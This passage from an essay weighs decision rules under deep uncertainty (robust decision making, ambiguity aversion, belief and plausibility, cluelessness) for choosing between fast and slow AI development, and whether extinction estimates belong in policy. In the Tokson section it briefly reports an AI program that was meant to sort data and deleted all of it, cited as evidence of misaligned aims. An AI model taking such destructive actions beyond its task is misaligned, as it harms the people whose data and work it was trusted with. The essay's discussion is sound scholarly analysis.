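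Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. Weights on a list are probabilities only if exactly one item on the list is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have no precise degree of belief. On this view, the whole set of probabilities describes one imprecise state of mind, and 1% and 30% are both part of that description rather than rival candidates for the correct probability. One can then measure how much of the set favours Slow without claiming that any particular member is right.

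They aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade. Writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also works only for sets of probabilities. Most RDM studies count futures instead, and since exactly one future will happen, the weights on those futures are hard to tell apart from probabilities. The Bayesian objection is therefore strongest against the version of RDM that analysts use most. Analysts can't defend that version with evidence from practice either, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made this way.

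### Preferring "good enough" to "best"

Even if robustness needs no hidden probabilities, one could look for the option that is best, rather than good enough, across the widest range of possibilities. Simon originally accepted good-enough options because searching for better ones takes effort, but that reason doesn't apply when Fast and Slow are both already available.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a different reason, taken from voting theory. They treat each probability distribution as a voter. Choosing the option that is best under the most distributions is then like plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite. Choosing the option that is good enough under the most distributions is like approval voting, where each voter names every acceptable candidate.

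Plurality voting suffers from vote-splitting, which can also happen when the votes come from the futures in the running example. On a log scale, Slow was better than Fast in 68% of them. Suppose officials replaced Slow with three almost identical plans, with delays of nine, ten and eleven years, and each was best in a third of the futures where Slow had been better. Each plan would win about 23% of the vote, and Fast would come first with 32%, although the risks hadn't changed. Under approval voting with a 10% limit on total risk, each slow plan would still have about 82% approval, against 74% for Fast. This is an advantage of approval voting, because anyone can divide a policy into as many variants as they like.

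It requires a fixed standard, such as a total risk of at most 10%. RDM studies usually define "good enough" by regret instead, and regret changes when someone adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad advise against using regret for this reason and for a second one that applies directly to AI. If an event made the Earth uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero even though the event was a catastrophe.

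This defence shows only that approval voting beats plurality voting. Other voting systems need no threshold, and Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the main obstacle to justifying "good enough". The threshold matters for the choice of pace because, on a log scale, a 1% limit on total risk favoured Fast and a 10% limit favoured Slow.

### Sets of probabilities and aversion to ambiguity

Economists call uncertainty about the right probabilities ambiguity. Several rules take a set of probability distributions as their input, with each distribution supplied by a model or an expert. Write *S*(*a*, *m*) for the chance of survival under option *a* according to model *m*. The best-known rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived in 1989 from conditions that leave out the sure-thing principle, is

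maximise over *a*: min over *m* of *S*(*a*, *m*)

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies maximin to models instead of futures. Suppose the two laboratory heads, who put AI risk at 1% and 30%, both accept a delay risk of 3%, and delay halves AI risk. The total risk is then 1% or 30% under Fast and about 3.5% or 18% under Slow, so the rule picks Slow. A more permissive rule, maximality, forbids an option only if some other option is better under every model, so it allows both paces here. Mogensen and Thorstad object to both rules because a single extreme model can decide the choice under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and can keep a bad option permissible under maximality.

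The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, gives every model some influence:

maximise over *a*: sum over *m* of *μ*(*m*) × Φ(*S*(*a*, *m*))

Here *μ*(*m*) is the weight the decision maker puts on model *m*, and Φ is a function that rises with the chance of survival. If Φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as maximising expected value. If Φ flattens as survival becomes more likely, the decision maker is averse to ambiguity and prefers options on which the models agree.

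A simple choice for the running example is Φ(*S*) = −(1 − *S*)². This ranks the options by an adjusted risk of catastrophe, found by squaring the risk under each model, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The adjusted risk is higher than the average risk unless the models agree, in which case the two are equal.

All the models in the following table have equal weight. In every row, AI risk averages 10%, delay risk averages 5.3% and delay halves AI risk. The two paces therefore have equal expected value, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

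| What the models disagree about | Adjusted risk, Fast | Adjusted risk, Slow | Better pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 10.0% | Tie |
| AI risk is 1% or 19% | 13.5% | 10.9% | Slow |
| Delay risk is 0.53% or 10% | 10.0% | 11.0% | Fast |
| AI risk is 1% or 19%, and delay risk is 0.53% or 10% | 13.5% | 11.8% | Slow |
| AI risk is 7% or 13%, and delay risk is 0.53% or 10% | 10.4% | 11.1% | Fast |

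Aversion to ambiguity can therefore favour either pace. Slow halves the disagreement about AI risk but adds disagreement about delay risk, which doesn't affect Fast. Someone who says "we don't understand this technology, so we should slow down" assumes that people understand the dangers of a ten-year delay better. Heal and Millner report a similar general result for climate policy, where greater aversion to ambiguity calls for larger emissions cuts if cutting more narrows the gap between the models' predictions, and for smaller cuts if it widens the gap.

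In the same framework, the decision maker judges a small change in policy as if the pessimistic models had more weight than *μ* gives them. The adjusted weight of model *m* is proportional to *μ*(*m*) × Φ′(*S*(*a*, *m*)), where Φ′ is the slope of Φ. For Fast in the second row, the weight on the model with a 19% AI risk rises from 50% to 95%.

A Bayesian would object that someone who uses this Φ would accept a known AI risk of 13% to avoid an uncertain one that averages 10%. If the weights are right, that choice raises the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points in return for knowing the odds. Defenders can answer that nobody should trust the weights that much. But the formula requires weights, so people who can't agree on how much to give the AI Futures Project relative to the superforecasters can't use it together.

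Learning creates a further difficulty for Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A government that follows the rule may make a conditional plan, such as Test First, and later want to abandon the plan just because time has passed. Heal and Millner note that this can't happen if the set of distributions satisfies a condition called rectangularity, which the smooth model doesn't need.

### Belief and plausibility

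Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single number with a statement of how much people know, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, its probability is 1/3.

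For AI, an expert would divide certainty into three parts that add up to one. *C* is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, *N* is the strength of the evidence against it, and *I* is ignorance. Then

belief = *C*

plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would reach their figure if *N* were 49.95% and ignorance were 50%, and the concerned experts would reach theirs if *N* were 0.15% and ignorance were 99.8%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups for these separate figures, however, and Lohn thinks they probably differed on belief too.

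Converting to a probability by dividing *C* by *C* + *N* implicitly assumes that the unknown part splits between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same ratio as the known part. The concerned group's 25% would therefore rest on 0.2% of the relevant evidence. Splitting the unknown part equally would give 50% for that group and 25% for the sceptics, a 2-fold difference instead of a 250-fold one.

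There is also more than one way to combine experts' judgments. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each assigns the remaining weight to safety. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety, and the remaining 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

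| What the remaining 85% and 80% represent | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts considered 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting answers, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. The practical proposal is that officials keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask separately how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

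That would help a committee find out what its members disagree about, but it doesn't provide a way to choose a pace. Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy. But a catastrophe caused by a ten-year delay would also be highly plausible, because so little is known about the effects of such a delay, and officials would need to ask the same questions about it.

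### When neither pace is better

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that, unlike most of these, often leaves options unranked. Under his rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, and otherwise the decision maker stays with the status quo. If delay halves AI risk, and everyone on the committee puts AI risk above 1.8% and delay risk below 0.9%, Slow is better under every combination of their estimates. If the committee adds a superforecaster who puts AI risk at 0.38%, the two paces become incomparable. Heal and Millner find the rule too conservative, because one contrary model out of a thousand is enough to prevent a ranking. For AI it is also unclear which pace counts as the status quo.

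DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues for a much broader kind of incomparability. The argument concerns people who want to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times, and it has three premises:

- To prefer one action on these grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better.
- If the person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, there is no such reason in either direction.
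- Everyone's picture is that coarse, because many of the possible consequences have not occurred to anyone.

It follows that no action is better than any other on these grounds. One of DiGiovanni's examples, described in the reply *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, is pausing AI. A pause gives safety research and governments time to catch up, but reckless developers may ignore it, and capability may jump when it ends. Because there is no agreed way to weigh these effects, or others nobody has thought of, DiGiovanni sees no impartial reason to prefer either pausing or continuing.

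A decision maker who accepted this could choose either pace. DiGiovanni stresses that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still count, so the choice need not be random. An official could favour Slow because of a promise to other governments, or Fast out of duty to patients who are ill now, but could not defend either pace as better for the world as a whole. DiGiovanni thinks the seemingly safe alternative of gathering resources until people know more has the same problem, because nobody can tell whether those resources will do more good than harm.

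Critics have attacked each premise. Some say that people have to choose something, so they must have a ranking. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give them a reason for their choice. Others say that unknown consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Others point out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so a best guess about the far future should count for something. DiGiovanni grants that this is evidence, but sees no principled way to weigh it against the possibility that intuitions about unfamiliar events are systematically wrong.

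Another objection is that treating options as incomparable can leave people worse off by their own standards. Suppose a government finds Fast and Slow incomparable. It adopts Slow, switches to Fast after three years, and returns to Slow a year later. By then developers have many more chips, and the slowdown is harder to enforce. Each switch was permissible, yet the government would have done better to stay with Slow throughout. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must judge each choice without regard to their earlier ones. A government that took its earlier choices into account could refuse the second switch. But governments change hands, and a new one may not feel bound by its predecessor's choices.

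It is also hard to tell where the argument stops applying. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options in everyday life, where they understand how things work and have succeeded before. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where trusting a best guess should end and suspending judgement should begin. For example, avoiding a button that is certain to cause an overall catastrophe is surely better for the world than pressing it. The boundary matters for the pace of AI development because a government usually has a narrower aim than the good of the whole cosmos. A government that wants only to keep its citizens alive until 2050 has fewer consequences to weigh, although it still has no experience of superintelligence.

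Some replies keep the set of probabilities but look for a rule that settles more choices. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests a less demanding rule than maximality. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* sets out the argument for maximality, which is that no distribution in the set is better grounded than another and the number of distributions on each side has no meaning. If that is right, it also undermines Mogensen and Thorstad's voting proposal, which depends on counting votes. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* proposes comparing only the worst cases, but finds them equally severe when the choice is whether to pause AI, so its rule also ends in a tie.

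DiGiovanni's conclusion is hard to refute for someone who accepts all three premises. But it applies just as much to preventing wars or curing malaria as to choosing the pace of AI development. Governments that act on those problems anyway can't consistently cite it as a reason to do nothing about AI.

### Extinction estimates in public policy

A narrower dispute is whether governments should use numerical estimates of extinction risk at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by two computer scientists, argues that they should not. There are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk, as there are for car crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective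 estimates, which differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Past accuracy is no guide to which forecasters to trust about very small risks. The essay describes two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that this forecaster is worse would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy. Someone could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

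The essay also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess doesn't provide one. It recommends policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. It rejects restrictions on AI development, which it considers likely to increase existential risk. One reader responded that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also ask which policies would help if the risk were high.

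Tokson (2024), a law professor, replies directly to the essay in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, arguing that experts can divide the risk into parts that have precedents, estimate each part and multiply the results. One part is whether anyone will build AI more capable than people, and machines already exceed people in many narrow fields. Another is whether such AI would pursue aims that people don't share. Existing systems have done so, as when a program meant to sort data deleted all of it. The last part is whether the result would be extinction, for which Tokson points to the species that people and invasive animals have wiped out.

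Breaking the risk into parts makes a disagreement easier to locate, but it doesn't make the total precise. If two people differ by a factor of three on each of three parts, always in the same direction, their totals differ by a factor of 27, which is about the gap between the superforecasters and the median researcher. Some of the precedents are also weaker than others. The evidence about capabilities and misbehaviour comes from AI systems, but the evidence about extinction comes from animals that could not negotiate, switch anything off or prepare in advance.

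Published numbers have other uses. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that they convey more than words such as "likely", show when people change their minds, and let others hold forecasters to account. The essay accepts some of this, since it favours forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

Tokson also argues that governments have long regulated climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and that they should use maximin when a technology might cause a catastrophe. Like other appeals to precaution, this argument doesn't settle how fast to develop AI if delay may also be catastrophic. He concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of AI outweigh its uncertain harms.

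Neither side estimates the risk of delay. The essay puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict development, and Tokson wants governments to act before anyone can quantify the danger. A government that applied the essay's standard consistently would have to reject both "we must hurry or lose to a rival" and "we must stop or go extinct", because no track record supports either claim.
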